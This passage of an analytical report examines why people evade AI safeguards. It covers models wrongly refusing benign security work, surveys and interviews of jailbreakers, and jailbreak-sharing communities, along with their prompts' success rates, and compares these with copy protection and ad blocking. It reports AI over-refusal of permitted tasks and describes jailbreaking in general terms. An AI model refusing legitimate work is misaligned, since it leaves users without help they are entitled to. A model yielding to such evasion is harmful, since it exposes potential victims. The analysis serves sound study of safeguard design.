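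Some of the refusals were not clearly mistakes. One student asked for a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, and Llama declined. The student wanted it for training, but Anthropic now lists attacks on passwords as high-risk dual use and would block the request on purpose. Anthropic lists malware analysis and defensive configuration as benign uses, so refusing those requests is an error by its own standard. They had some of the highest refusal rates in the study.

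Campbell and colleagues conclude that models react to how closely a prompt resembles harmful material and fail to reason about intent. Their evidence comes from programs they trained to predict which prompts the models would refuse. A program that used a numerical representation of each prompt's meaning scored 0.827, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. One that used only attack vocabulary and claims of authorisation scored 0.572. This is good evidence that the models were not simply matching prompts against a list of forbidden words. It is weaker evidence that they ignored intent, because refusals would also be predictable if the models had carefully weighed the danger of each task.

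It is also unclear how much a claim of authorisation should count. Anyone can type one, and Anthropic considers it a fault that the model underlying Fable 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. A designer could reasonably train a model to ignore such claims. Refusing more often because of them makes sense only if attackers make them more often than honest users do, and the study doesn't show that. If a model does refuse more often, honest users learn to say less about themselves to get help.

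### Who pays for a wide margin

The argument for a wide margin is strongest where a single miss could be catastrophic. Suppose that answering one in a million requests in a biology margin would help someone build a weapon. Blocking them all is still worthwhile if that one answer would do more harm than the other 999,999 would do good. Anthropic thinks that Fable 5 could give such a person abilities they couldn't find elsewhere, and that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research. It also had to choose between launching with a crude classifier and delaying the model for weeks or months. Blocked users of its apps got an answer from a weaker model, so most of them lost only the difference between the two answers.

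This reasoning would justify blocking almost anything if the imagined harm were large enough, so it needs a realistic estimate of the risk for each kind of request. A question about giraffes has practically no chance of helping someone build a weapon. Blocking it is justified only while the classifier can't distinguish it from a question about viruses. The argument is stronger for virology and molecular design, where a harmless request and a harmful one may be identical.

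Critics can also object that safeguards harm people the designer never hears from. A missed attack may have victims and lead to an investigation, but there is usually nothing to investigate when a safeguard stops a student from understanding her homework or slows work on a drug, and the patients who might have taken the drug never know. Blocked users can't contest a classifier's decision either. Campbell and colleagues add that an AI agent defending a network may not be able to rephrase a refused request. It could fail unnoticed and leave the system exposed. Attackers who use tools without safeguards have none of these problems.

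Some blocked users complain publicly. An article on the French site Developpez.com, *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*, reports complaints from security researchers that simple tasks such as analysing code set off Fable 5's filters. But security researchers have professional standing and know how to reach the press, unlike most people who ask a chatbot about their blood tests.

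Anthropic says it keeps 30 days of traffic partly to reduce false positives. By sampling blocked requests from such records, a designer can find users who were blocked but never complained. The sample would still miss people who had stopped asking. If biologists gave up on Fable 5 after its first weeks, the number of blocks would have fallen even with the same classifier. Running each new classifier on a fixed set of harmless requests avoids this problem, as long as the set includes the questions people would ask if they expected an answer.

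## Jailbreaking out of curiosity, for fun or for an answer

Jailbreaking an AI model means prompting it to do something its safeguards are meant to stop. Honest users have a reason to try this when they are blocked by mistake, but people also do it for fun or to see where the limits are. Designers need to know how common these other motives are, because a more accurate classifier would reduce mistaken blocks but do little to deter people who seek out refusals.

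### How many ordinary users try

Grosse and Ebert surveyed UK chatbot users in June and July 2024. They screened 3,270 adults on Prolific, a platform for paid online studies, and matched the sample to the population by age, gender and ethnicity. About 36% used a chatbot at least once a week. Some of these weekly users did not complete the main questionnaire, and Grosse and Ebert removed others who failed a quality check or answered too fast, which left 906.

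Many people who jailbreak a chatbot don't think of it as jailbreaking, so the two researchers avoided the word. They asked whether a chatbot had ever intentionally refused a request, and then asked everyone who said yes whether they had tried to get the refused output anyway. Of the 351 people who had met a refusal, 231 had tried to get past one, about half of them more than once. The percentage depends on the base:

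| Base | People | Share who had tried to get past a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| All weekly users analysed | 906 | 25% |
| Weekly users with a reported answer about refusals | 834 | 28% |
| Weekly users who had met a refusal | 351 | 66% |

The 66% figure suggests that people normally try again after a refusal. Most weekly users who had never tried to get past a refusal had never been refused. If the sample is representative, by mid-2024 9–10% of all UK adults were weekly users who had tried to get past a refusal, which is too many people for a company to treat as attackers.

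The question was broad, however. Someone could answer yes after clarifying an ambiguous request or disguising a request for malware. Some of these 231 people may only have edited a message and retried after a refusal, as Anthropic advises. But the survey leaves out anyone who never saw a refusal because they began with a jailbreak prompt copied from a forum. It also counts everyone who tried, whether or not they succeeded.

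Participants could give several reasons. Of the 231, 129 (56%) wanted to explore the chatbot's capabilities or limits, 121 (52%) wanted to have fun and 120 (52%) wanted particular information. These groups make up 14%, 13% and 13% of all 906 weekly users. The motives often overlapped, with 103 people naming at least two.

The other 111 people, or 48% of those who tried, did not say they wanted information. We can't tell from the survey how many of the 120 who did had a legitimate complaint, because Grosse and Ebert didn't ask what the information was. Two participants added explanations. One was writing a book with a gory scene, and the other knew that the chatbot "had interpreted my input incorrectly and I was doing nothing wrong". Both sound like honest users whom a better safeguard would have helped, but two comments are too few to generalize from.

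Men were twice as likely as women to have tried jailbreaking (168 of 520 men, or 32%, against 60 of 380 women, or 16%). The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But in Grosse and Ebert's regression, which also included age, education and self-rated skill with technology, none of the four characteristics reliably predicted who had tried. Men and women who tried also gave similar reasons.

### What enthusiasts say about their reasons

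A survey with three fixed answers can't reveal much about what people enjoy in jailbreaking. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who did it often. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and lasted nearly an hour on average. The team first approached the most active participants in online discussions of jailbreaking, then asked each to suggest others. The interviewees included professors, software engineers, an artist and someone who managed inventory at a cannabis farm.

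Most of them did it for fun. "Does it need a purpose?" one asked. Another described wondering what a model would do and then spending an unplanned hour or two on the question. Between seven and 13 participants were also worried about what AI might do. One of them wanted the public to see that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not have the technology under control. Another wanted developers to learn which products they shouldn't build until someone fixed a known weakness.

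Some participants had professional reasons. A few already worked in red teams, groups that attack a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses, and one hoped to be hired for this work. Many also mentioned the credit they got from others online. One participant's joke about ChatGPT and the *Canterbury Tales* had reached about 100,000 people.

Fun and curiosity appear as motives in both studies. Half of the survey's jailbreakers also reported wanting an answer, which is not among the enthusiasts' main motives. The recruitment method probably explains the difference, since someone who rewords a medical question until a chatbot answers it has little reason to post about it. A designer who learned about jailbreaking only from the most visible jailbreakers would overlook many of the people a better safeguard would help.

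Some of the enthusiasts' games had alarming goals, such as getting a model to explain how to make an illegal drug or to suggest crimes. The players wanted the answer only as proof that they had won, so the evasion was honest, but anyone reading the log would see a request for a drug recipe.

Several participants had thought about when such play does harm. One said that a rude answer was no "big deal" if only the user saw it, but that it became a problem once it affected other people, as when someone tricks a public chatbot into insulting a stranger. Inie and colleagues add that private information is different, because a model that reveals it has a serious fault even if the user had to goad it for 20 exchanges.

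The study is much weaker evidence on how many jailbreakers are harmless. Inie and colleagues describe the activity as non-malicious, but they rely on what participants told them and acknowledge that people were unlikely to disclose anything illegal. They also chose to study people who share their methods openly, which leaves out criminals who keep theirs secret, so the non-malice they report follows partly from how they defined the activity. A sample of 28 enthusiasts also can't show how common each motive is. The team instead wanted to find the range of motives, and the most active people were a reasonable group to study for that.

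The sample was also mostly male, partly because only four of the 12 non-male people the team approached agreed to an interview. The participants were talking about the chatbots of 2022, which could do much less damage than the models of 2026.

### Prompts, prestige and bans

At the time of the interviews, jailbreaking was a loose social scene. One participant thought that perhaps a dozen people on Twitter were really active, and compared their exchanges to improvised comedy, in which each player builds on the last one's idea. The jailbreakers were careful to credit one another. They had no common library, and shared most of their knowledge as screenshots on Twitter, Reddit, Discord and Slack. Only one participant reported being criticized for publishing, by someone who feared that it would make jailbreaking a craze.

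Early in 2023 Alex Albert, a 22-year-old computer science student, created Jailbreak Chat, a website that collected jailbreak prompts from Reddit and other forums, as Metz (2023) describes in *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts*. Visitors could add their own prompts, try other people's and vote on how well they worked. The votes gave prompt writers a public measure of their skill and helped other visitors choose what to try. Albert's newsletter soon had several thousand followers. He compared a successful jailbreak to unlocking the next level of a video game.

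Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the non-profit Data & Society, told Metz that this was part of a long tradition of playful hacking. It goes back at least to the "phone phreaks" of the 1950s, who explored the telephone network and learned to make free calls. The word "jailbreak" comes from iPhone owners who removed Apple's restrictions to install their own apps.

Some of the uses were trivial. Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, used a jailbreak to make ChatGPT predict the winner of a college basketball tournament, which it got wrong. But Albert had also used jailbreaks to get instructions for building weapons, and his site was open to people who wanted them for other reasons.

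An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company encouraged people to push the limits of its models, but that it would warn, suspend or even ban users who kept submitting prompts that broke its policies. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, shared one of Albert's posts and wrote that "democratized red teaming" was one reason the company released its models. He said the company was considering a bounty programme that would pay people for reporting weaknesses.

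OpenAI and Anthropic have since offered bounties for serious jailbreaks. Bounties suit people who want professional recognition or are worried about AI, but they offer little to a user who only wants to see what a chatbot will say.

Competitions can satisfy that curiosity with less risk. In HackAPrompt, a global contest that Inie and colleagues describe, players worked through ten levels of increasingly constrained tasks. The goal was almost always to make the model print a fixed, harmless phrase, so players could prove their skill without obtaining anything dangerous. But companies and competitors don't always agree on the terms. An interview on the podcast Latent Space covers a dispute over Anthropic's jailbreak challenge. The dispute involved interface bugs and open-source data.

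The interview was with the best-known jailbreaker, who uses the pseudonym Pliny the Liberator, and a collaborator. By then the jailbreaking scene had named groups, including the BT6 hacker collective and the BASI community, and a political argument. Another interview with Pliny led Downes (2025) to ask whether AI guardrails censor users. Someone who thinks they do is disputing the rule itself, and none of the survey's three fixed answers covers that motive.

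Jailbreaking had a large audience by late 2025. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that on 18 December Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, a forum with over 229,000 users. Reddit's notice cited a rule that usually covers interference with the site's normal operation, and users said they had received no warning. Around the same time, X announced terms for January 2026 that forbid jailbreaking and "prompt engineering" intended to override safety controls. Users who break these terms can lose their accounts. PiunikaWeb suggested that the major platforms were coordinating, but it gave no evidence beyond the timing.

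Some of the forum's users moved to Discord, and others set up a replacement site. Its web address was registered on 20 December, two days after the ban, according to urlert, a service that profiles websites. The most committed members can reorganise quickly. A ban may still deter casual readers, who are less likely to follow a community to a new site, but no one has published figures on how many of them followed this one.

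Discord was already important before the ban. *PrompTrend* (2025), a study that tracked jailbreaks across online communities, found that 42.9% of them first appeared on Discord. It attributes this partly to Discord's real-time channels and light moderation. Moving discussion there also makes defenders' work harder, because those who watch only formal collections of prompts see attacks late. Professional red teamers told Inie and colleagues that they had built their methods from what hobbyists posted publicly on Twitter.

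Brockman predicted in 2023 that the stakes would rise a lot, and in June 2026 the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found in Fable 5 proved him right. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of it as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", meaning that it worked only for certain requests. But Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the resulting US order also covered Mythos 5 and applied to all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States. A hobbyist who published a similar jailbreak might have a harmless purpose and still cause other honest users to lose access.

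### Whether "jailbreaking" is the right word

Grosse and Ebert doubt that "jailbreaking" describes what most of their participants did, and suggest that "exploring a new technology" may fit better. When Inie and colleagues asked the enthusiasts what they called the activity, six said "prompt engineering", four said "red teaming" and only two said "jailbreaking". Others preferred "alchemy" or "spellcasting".

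The word used for this behavior can affect how a company responds. If a company reads "a quarter of users jailbreak" as "a quarter of users attack us", it may suspend users when a clearer explanation of the refusal would have been enough. "Red teaming" can mislead in the other direction by suggesting that someone is working for the defenders, which is hardly true of a person who posts a working prompt and never tells the developer.

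People who want to cause harm can also use a published jailbreak prompt. In August 2026, Todd reported in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* that a service aimed at cybercriminals was reselling jailbroken access to the chatbot Grok. There is therefore a market for jailbreaks, though nothing in the report links this one to hobbyists.

Most published prompts don't work, however. In *PrompTrend*'s tests, prompts from Discord succeeded 2.8% of the time, compared with 2.1% for Reddit and 1.3% for the code-sharing site GitHub. Developers also keep updating their models, so a prompt that works today may fail next week. But trying many prompts takes little effort. If each of 50 prompts had an independent 2.8% chance of success, at least one would work about three times out of four. Similar prompts tend to fail together, so the real odds are lower, but a persistent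 attacker still succeeds much more often than the rates for single prompts suggest.

Grosse and Ebert's objection is therefore convincing for people who try jailbreaks in a private chat, as most of the 231 probably did, but much weaker for people who publish prompts that work. Those who publish may be just as curious and well-meaning, but "exploring" doesn't describe the publishing, which affects everyone else.

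## Rules that users dispute: copy protection and advertising

Someone who thinks that AI guardrails are censorship objects to the rule itself, so a more accurate classifier won't satisfy her. Copy protection and online advertising have met the same objection for over two decades. Record labels removed copy protection, game publishers kept it, websites tried to shut out people who block adverts, and one ad-blocking company made a deal with advertisers. Researchers have measured some of the effects of these responses.

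### Whose interest a restriction serves

A restriction may protect the user, the public (as a filter on weapons information does) or the operator's income. Digital rights management (DRM), the technical locks on copyrighted works and devices, mainly protects income. Halderman and Felten's *Lessons from the Sony CD DRM Episode* calls the goals of CD locks "purely economic". Advertising also exists to earn money. Neither is a safety mechanism in the strict sense. Someone who copies a CD may cost the label a sale but puts nobody in danger.

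Many restrictions serve several interests. Record labels argue that copying leaves them less money to invest in new music, which would hurt listeners too. A chatbot's filters protect possible victims and also protect its maker from lawsuits and bad publicity. If a company bans erotic fiction for adults because it worries about its image, the ban is more like copy protection on a CD than like a weapons filter.

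Evidence from copy protection and advertising can show how honest people respond to a restriction that seems to serve someone else, and whether they come back when the operator loosens it. But it can't show how much harm a mistake would do in AI. A record label that drops copy protection and loses money can measure the loss and restore the protection on next year's albums, whereas if an AI company wrongly lifts a weapons filter, people who had no say in the decision may die.

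### Lawful uses that locks prevent

Zhang (2014), in *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail*, lists lawful things that a digital lock can prevent, such as making a backup, lending a song to a friend or using a work for research. Buyers can also lose their music if the shop closes or changes its system.

Locks on other products cause similar problems. A farmer may not be able to repair a tractor because its maker has locked the software, and a blind reader may own an e-book that her screen reader can't open. Security researchers may have to get past a lock to find out whether it is safe. US law bans getting past these locks even for many uses that copyright law allows, though it exempts some of them.

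Copy protection rules don't follow copyright law closely. Halderman and Felten found that the software on protected CDs let a buyer burn three copies for friends, which the label could have forbidden, but stopped her from moving the music to her iPod, which was legal. They point out that Sony's own portable players competed with Apple's.

A buyer who bypassed copy protection to copy songs to her iPod was an honest evader, because she had already paid for the music. The label might have wanted to charge her extra for the iPod version, but breaking its rules isn't harmful in itself.

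### The Sony BMG case

In 2005, Sony BMG was the world's second-largest record label. It had put copy-protection software called XCP on 52 titles (about 4.7 million CDs) and a similar program called MediaMax on 37 titles (over 20 million CDs). When a buyer put one of these discs into a Windows computer, the disc installed software that interfered with copying. MediaMax installed some of its software before showing the licence agreement, and left it there even if the buyer declined.

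XCP also contained a rootkit, a tool that hides files and programs from a computer's owner and operating system. It hid the copy protection, but the US Federal Trade Commission's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2007) explains that malicious software could also use it to hide from the computer's security software. MediaMax had a different flaw, which could let someone with limited rights on a computer take full control of it.

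The Finnish antivirus company F-Secure told Sony BMG about the rootkit on 4 October 2005. *The Magnificence of the Disaster* (Mulligan and Perzanowski, 2007) reports that the label took no discernible action until 31 October, when security expert Mark Russinovich announced that he had found the rootkit on his own machine. Thomas Hesse, who ran Sony BMG's digital business, then told a radio interviewer that most people "don't even know what a rootkit is, so why should they care about it?"

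Within days, criminals were emailing a program that tried to use the rootkit to hide. Antivirus companies quickly learned to detect it, which probably discouraged others. But over half a million networks contained at least one computer with XCP, and the tools that Sony BMG offered for removing its copy protection opened new security holes.

A buyer who had kept the lock off her computer would have been safer than one who accepted it. She would also have protected other people, because attackers can use a hijacked computer to send spam or attack other computers. Some of the label's musicians sided with the fans. The band My Morning Jacket told fans how to avoid the lock on its album and sent unprotected copies to over a hundred of them.

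The legal ban on circumvention made the danger harder to discover. Mulligan and Perzanowski note that other researchers had found problems with Sony BMG's locks before Russinovich did, but that legal fears had discouraged them from publishing. They recommend a permanent exemption for security research and for tools that remove harmful locks.

Sony BMG recalled the XCP discs at a cost of about $6.5 million and spent millions more settling lawsuits. Van Zant's album, one of those affected, fell from 887th to 1,392nd in Amazon's music chart in a day after customer reviews warned about its copy protection. It was 25,802nd by late November, but few people could have bought it by then because of the recall. Its sales hardly changed in physical shops, where buyers didn't see the reviews.

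The label settled with the FTC in January 2007 without admitting it had broken the law. It agreed to describe its locks on the packaging, get consent before installing them and stop hiding them. It also had to pay customers up to $150 if trying to remove XCP had damaged their computers. The FTC was treating people who had tried to remove a safeguard as injured customers. "Consumers' computers belong to them," its chairman, Deborah Platt Majoras, said in the FTC's *CDs’ Embedded Content Protection Software Posed Security Risks, Limited CD Use*.

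Halderman and Felten trace part of the problem to the companies that made the copy-protection software. These were start-ups with little reputation to lose, and they benefited from getting their software onto as many computers as possible. A record label that didn't understand the technology couldn't easily stop them from taking risks with its customers. Halderman and Felten also warn that strong-arm tactics, such as forced updates, give users another reason to remove the software.

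This case shows that the operator can be wrong about who needs protecting from whom. Most DRM doesn't contain a rootkit, though, so the case isn't evidence that evading DRM usually makes people safer.

### What happened when labels removed their locks

The labels' copy protection had little chance of stopping piracy. Halderman and Felten explain that one unprotected copy on a file-sharing network is enough to supply the whole world, and that every commercially valuable song was available there by the time it came out. In April 2007 EMI became the first of the four major labels to remove DRM from its whole digital catalogue. Its head of digital operations, Barney Wragg, told Zhang that DRM was a nuisance to customers and had never stopped flagrant piracy. The other three labels had done the same by April 2009.

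Zhang used those two years as a natural experiment. She collected monthly US sales data for 5,864 albums by 634 artists and compared the change in EMI's digital sales with the change at the labels that still used locks. Anything that affected all labels equally, such as the growth of Apple's iTunes store, cancels out in this comparison.

Removing DRM raised EMI's digital sales by about 10%. Other versions of the analysis gave estimates from 8% to 13%, and EMI's sales had not been growing faster than the other labels' beforehand. The comparison with those labels isn't perfect, because they began selling some music without DRM on Amazon in the autumn of 2007, but EMI's sales had already risen sharply by then.

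Most of the benefit went to obscure music. Sales rose by 30% for albums that had sold under 25,000 copies in their first three years, and by 24% for those under 100,000. Zhang thinks people discovered this music when friends shared it. To test this, she looked at albums that EMI's artists had released on other labels, which EMI's decision hadn't unlocked. Sales of the less popular ones rose too. Since these albums were no more convenient to use than before, discovery is a good explanation for at least part of the rise.

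The effect on hits is much less certain. For albums that had sold over a million copies, Zhang's results are consistent with anything from a fall in sales of about a third to a rise of nearly a quarter. These albums made up 69% of sales in her sample, while those that had sold under 50,000 copies made up 2%. Even a small loss on hits could therefore outweigh a large gain on obscure albums. Zhang estimates that EMI sold about 815,000 more albums, worth over $8 million, but her estimate includes no loss on the biggest sellers. The 10% figure is an average across albums, so it doesn't mean that the label's income rose by 10%.

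Zhang's figures cover only purchases, so they don't show that piracy fell either. She acknowledges that illegal copying may have grown by more than sales did.

Sinha, Machado and Sellman (2010), in *Don't Think Twice, It's All Right*, surveyed 816 students in 2007 and another 1,312 in 2008, and used the answers to model what they would pay for music. The students were willing to pay more for songs without DRM, partly because those songs would play on different devices. The model predicts that removing DRM would turn some committed pirates into paying customers. But students may not behave as they say they would, and older listeners may behave differently.

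Vernik, Purohit and Desai (2011), in *Music Downloads and the Flip Side of Digital Rights Management*, reach a similar result with a mathematical model in which people choose between CDs, legal downloads and pirated copies. In the model, removing DRM makes downloads compete more strongly with CDs, so both become cheaper and some people who would have pirated music buy it instead. The model shows only that this can happen. Zhang reports that prices stayed fairly constant during her study, so falling prices probably don't explain EMI's gains. The model also shows that less piracy can mean lower profits, in which case a label would have a reason to keep DRM even though it increases piracy.

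### Games and the first twelve weeks

Game publishers have better evidence for keeping their copy protection. William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, studied 86 PC games protected by Denuvo, a widely used system, and released on the online shop Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022. He compared games whose protection pirates had broken with similar games that were still protected.

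The loss depended on how soon the crack came. WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024) gives these figures from the study:

| When pirates crack the game | Estimated loss of total revenue |
|---|---|
| In the week of release | About 20% |
| Six weeks after release | About 5% |
| Twelve weeks after release | Close to zero |

heise online's *Copy protection for games does not have to last long* gives a mean loss of 15% over the first twelve weeks, with a median of 20%. After that, most games sell so little that a crack hardly matters. Volckmann concludes that publishers have "little justification" for keeping Denuvo longer than three months, especially since players dislike it and it can cause technical problems.

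Volckmann also found that neither price nor user ratings explained how quickly pirates cracked a game. This makes the comparison fairer, because if pirates had cracked the best games first, the cracked games would have differed from the others in quality as well as protection. The revenue figures are less reliable because publishers don't release sales data. Volckmann had to infer revenue from new Steam reviews and player counts, as KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release* notes.

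The study also can't show how many customers Denuvo drives away, because every game in it launched with Denuvo. Players who refuse to buy any protected game are missing from the sales of both cracked and uncracked games. Publishers would have to subtract those lost sales, and Denuvo's fees, from the 20%.

Zhang's and Volckmann's results are compatible. A locked song was already available free elsewhere, so the lock mostly inconvenienced people who had paid. A new game may have no free version for weeks, and some players will buy it rather than wait. A safeguard therefore helps most when people can't easily get the same thing elsewhere. Anthropic applied similar reasoning when it let Fable 5 look for vulnerabilities that other models could also find.

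### Who blocks adverts, and why

An ad blocker is a browser extension or app that stops adverts from loading. People who use one don't break a digital lock, and many never agreed to see adverts. But most free websites depend on advertising, so Brunton and Nissenbaum's question about free riding also applies to ad blocking.

Estimates of how many people block adverts depend on what the survey counts. In a January 2024 survey by the polling company YouGov, 52% of consumers in 48 markets had installed or used a blocker, according to EMARKETER's *FAQ on ad blocking*. Another research company, GWI, found that 21% of consumers use one regularly and 11% occasionally.

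YouGov's breakdown suggests that the 52% is too broad for most purposes. About 25% had a blocker on their web browser, 11% on their phone and 9% on both. The remaining 7% used one that they hadn't installed themselves, perhaps on a shared computer, so they hadn't deliberately evaded anything. The survey also counted software that blocks tracking but may leave adverts visible.

The newest figures come from eyeo's *Ad-blocking report 2026* (2026), which also uses GWI's data. It puts the rate at 33% in the United States, 31% in Germany and 27% in the United Kingdom. Worldwide, the rate fell from 37% in 2021 to 30% in 2025. The company, which owns the blocker Adblock Plus, says the rate fell because the number of internet users grew faster than the number of people blocking adverts. For their number to stay level, the number of internet users would have had to grow by about 23% in those four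 years, and if it grew by less, some people gave up blocking.

Annoyance is a common motive for blocking adverts. EMARKETER mentions people who feel overwhelmed by the number of adverts, particularly autoplaying videos and adverts that cover the page. A blocker suits these people, but a website with fewer adverts might too.

Others want to avoid tracking. In a 2024 survey by eyeo and The Harris Poll, 96% of people who used ad-filtering software said they took active steps to protect their privacy online. EMARKETER concludes that privacy is still a primary driver of ad blocking, but the figure doesn't establish that, because someone may use strong passwords for privacy and an ad blocker to stop noisy videos. Eyeo also sells ad-filtering technology, so it has an interest in presenting its users as careful people.

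Ad blockers can also protect people from crime. In December 2022, the FBI advised the public to use one when searching the web, because criminals were buying search adverts that imitated real companies and led to harmful sites. As in the Sony BMG case, evading the operator's system can make a user safer. A website can't settle the dispute just by explaining that it needs the money, because some readers have good reason to distrust the adverts.

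### Blocking, detection and counter-blocking

Most ad blockers use lists of the addresses and page elements that adverts come from, and volunteers keep many of these lists. Websites responded by adding code that detects a missing advert and asks the reader to switch off her blocker or pay. The volunteers then added the detection code to their lists. Each side can keep responding to the other, and readers who don't want adverts only have to keep their blocker up to date.

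People's ad-blocking habits also change for reasons unrelated to this contest. Digiday reports that ad-blocking on desktop computers fell after 2016, which an eyeo executive attributed mainly to people spending less time on desktops. Mobile ad-blocking rose by 64% between 2016 and 2019, to 527 million users, and much of that growth came from UC Browser, which was popular in Asia. A publisher that introduced an ad-block detector in 2016 might have wrongly credited it with the fall on desktops.

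Google can do more about ad blocking than an ordinary website can, because it makes the Chrome browser and owns YouTube. Between 2024 and 2025 it switched off older Chrome extensions in favor of a new system that limits how extensions can filter web traffic. The full version of uBlock Origin, a popular ad blocker, no longer works in Chrome, although its developer offers a simpler version and Firefox still supports the full one. Google says the change improves security, privacy and speed. Critics point out that the company earns most of its income from advertising. Both can be true, but users who suspect that Google is protecting its advertising income have less reason to believe its stated reasons.

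In 2023 YouTube began telling people with ad blockers to allow adverts or subscribe, and it stopped playing videos for some who did neither. Wired reported in November that ad-blocking companies had seen record numbers of uninstallations in October, but also record numbers of new installations as users looked for a blocker that still worked. Ghostery, which makes one of the blockers, had about as many installations as uninstallations.

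In June 2024, developers of blocking tools reported that YouTube was testing putting adverts into the video stream, which makes them harder to separate from the video. YouTube can restrict ad blockers further because many of its videos are available nowhere else. A newspaper that shuts out readers with ad blockers may lose them to another newspaper.

### The Acceptable Ads bargain

In 2011, Adblock Plus introduced a compromise called the Acceptable Ads programme, which lets through adverts that meet published standards for size, placement and labelling. It still blocks pop-ups and videos that start by themselves. The programme is on by default, but users can turn it off to block all adverts.

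A website or advertising company applies to join, and Adblock Plus checks that its adverts meet the standards. Most participants pay nothing, but a company that gains more than ten million extra advert views a month pays a fee, usually 30% of the extra revenue. Since 2017, the standards have been controlled by a separate committee with members from advertising, publishing and user groups.

The programme gives websites some income from people who would otherwise have seen no adverts, and gives advertisers a reason to make their adverts less irritating. It is less clear how many users have accepted the bargain, since few people change default settings and some may not know that the exception exists. Those who do know can switch it off or install a stricter blocker for free, so those who leave it on presumably don't mind the adverts much.

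The bargain also suits people who block adverts because they are noisy better than people who worry about privacy. The standards mostly concern what adverts look like, so the first group gets most of what they want automatically. But the blocker allows adverts that track users by default, and people who worry about privacy have to find a separate setting that allows only adverts without tracking by outside companies.

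Publishers and advertising groups have called the programme extortion because, in their view, the company created an obstacle between them and their readers and now charges them to remove it. Its defenders reply that users chose to install the blocker, that paying doesn't exempt anyone from the standards, and that fees from large companies keep the blocker free.

The reply is a better answer to the accusation of extortion than to the accusation that the fee is a toll. A fee that only covered the cost of checking adverts would not need to rise with a participant's revenue. The company also earns more when it lets more adverts through, while people install a blocker to see fewer. The committee reduces this conflict of interest, but it doesn't control the fees.

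The publisher Axel Springer took the dispute to court in Germany. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice ruled that neither the blocker nor the paid exceptions were unfair competition. In July 2025 the court told a lower court to reconsider a separate claim that ad-blocking infringes the copyright in a website's code.

### Removing the lock but keeping the rule

Removing DRM from music left buyers with no locks to evade, but sharing files with strangers was still illegal. EMI, for example, stopped using DRM but still prohibited sharing and could sue people who did it. It is unknown whether people obeyed the rule any better afterwards, which would depend partly on how normal piracy seemed to them. But a buyer who only wanted to move a song to another device no longer had to bypass DRM as a pirate would. An AI company can similarly lift a filter on, say, violent fiction and still forbid users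 from using such fiction to harass real people.

The Acceptable Ads programme probably changed how much advertising people block more than it changed how many people use ad blockers. A person who sees a few quiet adverts through Adblock Plus still counts as an ad-block user in a survey, though the website earns something from the visit. This compromise is possible because some adverts are less intrusive than others. Similarly, a designer can have a system answer a dual-use question in general terms and leave out the dangerous details, but there may be no useful compromise on a request for a working weapon.

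Tightening the protections had the most varied results. Denuvo delayed piracy for long enough to protect sales, YouTube's measures against ad blockers led some people to give up their blockers and others to look for better ones, and Sony BMG's hidden software gave customers a new reason to remove it. A delay that is long enough for a game publisher may be of little use to an AI company, because the publisher needs its copy protection to hold for only about twelve weeks, while a filter on weapons information has to hold for as long as the information is dangerous.

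## Watermarks and logs: when a safeguard makes the user traceable

Unlike a copy lock or a noisy advert, a watermark or a log doesn't hinder the user while she works, but it may harm her months later, when an editor, an employer or a court reads it. She can't easily judge that risk in advance, because it depends on who looks and what they conclude. More accurate classifiers won't remove this objection, because the log would still contain her harmless requests even if none were flagged.

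### What marks reveal

A provenance tag is a signed note in an image file's metadata. It can record which program made the image, when, and how it was later edited, and anyone with suitable software can read it. Tags are easily lost, because some websites discard them when they resize an upload. A statistical watermark, like the one in Claude's word choices, is part of the content, so it stays in the text when someone pastes it into another document. It carries far less information than a tag, and a reader needs the secret key to find it.

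Neither kind of mark has to identify the user. If a company uses the same key for all its customers, the watermark shows only that its model produced the text. But if the company also keeps logs, it could search them for that text and find the account. So how traceable the user is depends partly on how long the company keeps the logs.

Colour laser printers raised the same problem decades ago. Many print a pattern of tiny yellow dots on each page, which helps the police catch counterfeiters. In 2005 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, decoded the dots of one Xerox model and found that they recorded the printer's serial number and the date and time of printing. In 2017 the news site The Intercept published a leaked report from the US National Security Agency with the dots still on it, and outside researchers read them.

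According to the FBI's sworn account, it found the source, Reality Winner, through records showing that six people had printed the report and that only one of them, Winner, had emailed the news site from a work computer. The account doesn't mention the dots. A source who avoids watermarks may therefore gain little if logs still record their activity.

A source who avoids a printer's tracking dots is an honest evader of that safeguard because she isn't forging banknotes, even if leaking the report is a crime. Someone who accepts a mark because she approves of its purpose has no guarantee that others will use it only for that purpose.

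### False labels and false accusations

In 2024 Meta labeled some real photographs "Made with AI" because their tags recorded the use of an AI editing tool, sometimes for a small retouch. Photographers complained, and Meta changed the label to "AI info". These tags are meant to keep people from being deceived about where an image came from. A photographer who removes the tag from a lightly retouched photo to avoid a misleading label deceives nobody about the scene, but if she had used AI to add people to a crowd, removing the tag would deceive viewers. A tag that lists the edits would be better for an honest photographer than no tag, as long as websites show the list rather than a single label.

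Writers have more to fear from AI-text detectors than from watermarks. These detectors need no watermark or key, and guess from a text's style whether a machine wrote it. Someone checking for a watermark can calculate how often text written without the key would match by chance, and set the threshold so that this almost never happens. Style detectors can't guarantee such a low rate of false matches, because some people naturally write in a style that the detectors classify as machine-written.

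In *GPT Detectors Are Biased against Non-Native English Writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) tested seven early AI-text detectors on 91 English-exam essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors attributed more than half of these essays to AI, but they rarely misclassified essays by American schoolchildren.

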